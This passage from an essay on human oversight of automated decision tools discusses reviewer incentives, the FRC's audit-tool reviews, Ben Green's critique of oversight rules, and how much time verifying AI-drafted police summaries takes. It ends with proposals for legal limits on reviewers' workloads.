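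None of these tests explicitly includes targets or bonuses. They address workload better, because they require a reviewer to do something that takes time, and an investigator can compare the number of cases with the hours available. Penalties for disagreeing are harder to address, because an employee may have full authority to depart from the system's recommendation but know that they will lose their job if they use it often.

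A court could reasonably decide that reviewers lack real authority if their employer punishes them for using it. The SCHUFA and Uber rulings don't go that far, but in both the court considered what happens in practice and not just the formal arrangement, so this would not be a large step. A person challenging a decision on this ground would need the employer's scorecards and disciplinary records. The judge in the American lawsuit over naviHealth's predictions ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of this kind.

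Some guidance does mention incentives. PANELFIT's *Focussing on profiling issues*, from an EU-funded project on data-protection ethics, advises organisations to give staff "the appropriate authority, incentives and support" to override a tool when necessary. This advice is right, but it isn't binding.

### Auditors who counted use but not quality

Regulators can also look at how an organisation monitors its tools, instead of judging individual decisions. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, did this at the country's six largest audit firms. Its review covered automated tools for assessing risks and gathering evidence, such as software that searches a company's accounts for unusual transactions.

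The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six firms formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality. Firms that tracked the tools mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets for certain key tools, but meeting those targets would not have shown whether its audits had got better or worse.

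The six audit firms had usage data for their tools but no equivalent figures on quality, which is striking because their business is checking other companies' figures. This doesn't mean that the tools harmed audits or that the firms ignored quality altogether. All six tested tools before releasing them, and they sometimes considered a tool's role when investigating the causes of a problem. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form, though others said they covered limitations in training. The firms' answers date from 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other productivity aids.

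The regulator, the FRC, has since planned another review and published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which suggests monitoring a tool's outputs, patterns of failure and effect on audit quality. It says reviewers should be competent to find errors and aware of automation bias, and may need to form their own view to compare with the tool's. The amount of review is left to professional judgement, and less may be appropriate if a tool has done well in testing.

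The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write documentation, although inspectors had seen only limited use in the audits they examined. The FRC plans to study how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI. There is no public evidence yet on whether those firms have closed the gap the FRC found in 2025.

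### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. One of his two objections is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. In experiments, people followed bad recommendations, overruled good ones and sometimes added biases of their own, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this.

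His second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe. An agency can justify buying a tool it otherwise couldn't, because a person will have the final say. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the developer can blame the caseworker who failed to stop it. On this view, a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the tool on its merits.

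Allegheny County's call workers showed that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. But they still followed more than half of the faulty mandatory labels, even though they had better working conditions than many reviewers have. This supports Green's point that adding a reviewer is not enough to make a bad tool acceptable.

The second objection applies even if reviewers sometimes succeed, because it requires only that officials approve tools without finding out whether they do. That is hard to deny, since few of the organisations in these cases had measured what share of errors their reviewers caught. It is less clear that removing oversight rules would make agencies more cautious, since some would probably buy the same tool and drop the reviewer.

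Green would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that case before the agency adopted the tool.

### Checking that takes as long as the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a different objection, based on policing. They argue that with a traditional tool such as a risk score, the software produces a number with a known error rate, and the officer adds context that it lacks. But a general-purpose model that summarises evidence or writes an assessment does the officer's own analysis. To find a mistake in that analysis, the officer must already know the right answer or work it out. Proper checking would then repeat the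 work the model was supposed to save, so a police force can't have both the full saving and real oversight.

Suppose a sergeant needs a two-page summary of a file of witness statements. Reading the file takes 60 minutes and writing the summary takes 30. A model drafts it almost instantly, with a reference for each sentence, and the sergeant can check those references in 15 minutes. Checking them will expose invented or distorted statements, but not a witness the model left out. To find omissions, the sergeant has to read the file and compare it with the draft, which takes perhaps 70 minutes in all.

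With a full check, using the model therefore saves the sergeant 20 minutes out of 90. That is more than one would expect from Relins and Birks's argument, because the sergeant still avoids most of the writing, but far less than the 75 minutes saved when the sergeant checks only the references. In an eight-hour day, the sergeant could finish five summaries alone, or six with the model and a full check. If a manager saw how fast the model writes and set a target of ten, the sergeant would have 48 minutes for each, too little to read the file. To leave room for review, managers have to base targets on the time saved after checking.

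One reply to Relins and Birks is that checking sometimes takes much less effort than doing the work. A reviewer can compare one notice period with a contract in seconds, and automated tests can run a program thousands of times. Good design can also reduce the effort. In one of the FRC's illustrative examples, a tool that summarises board minutes has to cite the passage behind each point and include anything whose relevance is uncertain. Citations make false statements easy to find, and including uncertain material should reduce omissions, though it gives the reviewer a longer summary to read. But an easy check may be a poor substitute for a full one. Relins and Birks cite research in which AI-written code often passed its automated tests but was still unfit for use.

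Another reply is to check a sample. If the sergeant's force fully checks one summary in ten and checks only the references in the rest, the average falls from 70 minutes to about 21, and the force can still estimate how often the model leaves out something important. Sampling is a sensible way to decide whether to keep using the tool, but it doesn't help a victim whose statement is missing from an unsampled summary. In the UK, the ICO's draft guidance says occasional spot checks are not enough for meaningful human involvement, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

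A police force could review a sample of its low-risk work and all of the rest, as software companies do with code. Relins and Birks doubt that police can tell which work is low-risk. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. This is a serious problem for documents that circulate widely, but less so for a document with one known use, such as a summary that only helps an officer find the right page.

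A tool may also have benefits besides the saving. An audit tool, for example, might examine every transaction when people could only have tested a sample. Under the FRC guidance, a higher risk of faulty output is acceptable in such a case if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find a serious error. Checking every flagged transaction may then be worthwhile even if it takes longer than the old audit did.

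Relins and Birks recommend pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is adequate evidence about specific tasks. The pause seems too broad if it would stop a force from using a model to find a page in a file, but it is reasonable for assessments that officers have no time to verify.

### Duties on the organisation

A law can also put the duty on whoever sets the workload. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they count available time, resources and clear responsibilities as parts of oversight itself. A reviewer can't supply most of these, so a rule that only lists the qualities of a good reviewer puts the duty on the wrong party.

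Lawmakers have limited workloads before, as with the 20-minute limit on European airport screeners' X-ray sessions. US federal rules for laboratories that screen cervical smears allow one person to examine at most 100 slides a day, over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes a slide. The laboratory must also have someone re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that the first reader found normal. Neither the speed limit nor the re-examination depends on the reader standing up to a manager.

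US federal rules for most private health plans forbid insurers to base the hiring, pay or promotion of claims reviewers on how likely they are to support refusing benefits. A similar rule for AI would forbid employers to reward or punish reviewers for how often they agree with a system. The rule would need to cover indirect targets such as naviHealth's, which counted days of care rather than refusals or disagreements. It would also need to let employers correct reviewers who are often wrong. Employers could have the cases reviewed a second time, which would show whether the reviewer or the system had made the mistake.

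A fixed limit like the one for smears suits items that take similar amounts of time to check. It would suit social workers' files or software changes less well, since one may take five minutes and the next two hours. For such work, a law could require the employer to measure how long a proper check takes, set its targets accordingly and keep the results for inspectors. Employers would have a reason to measure easy cases, so inspectors would need to repeat some of the measurements.
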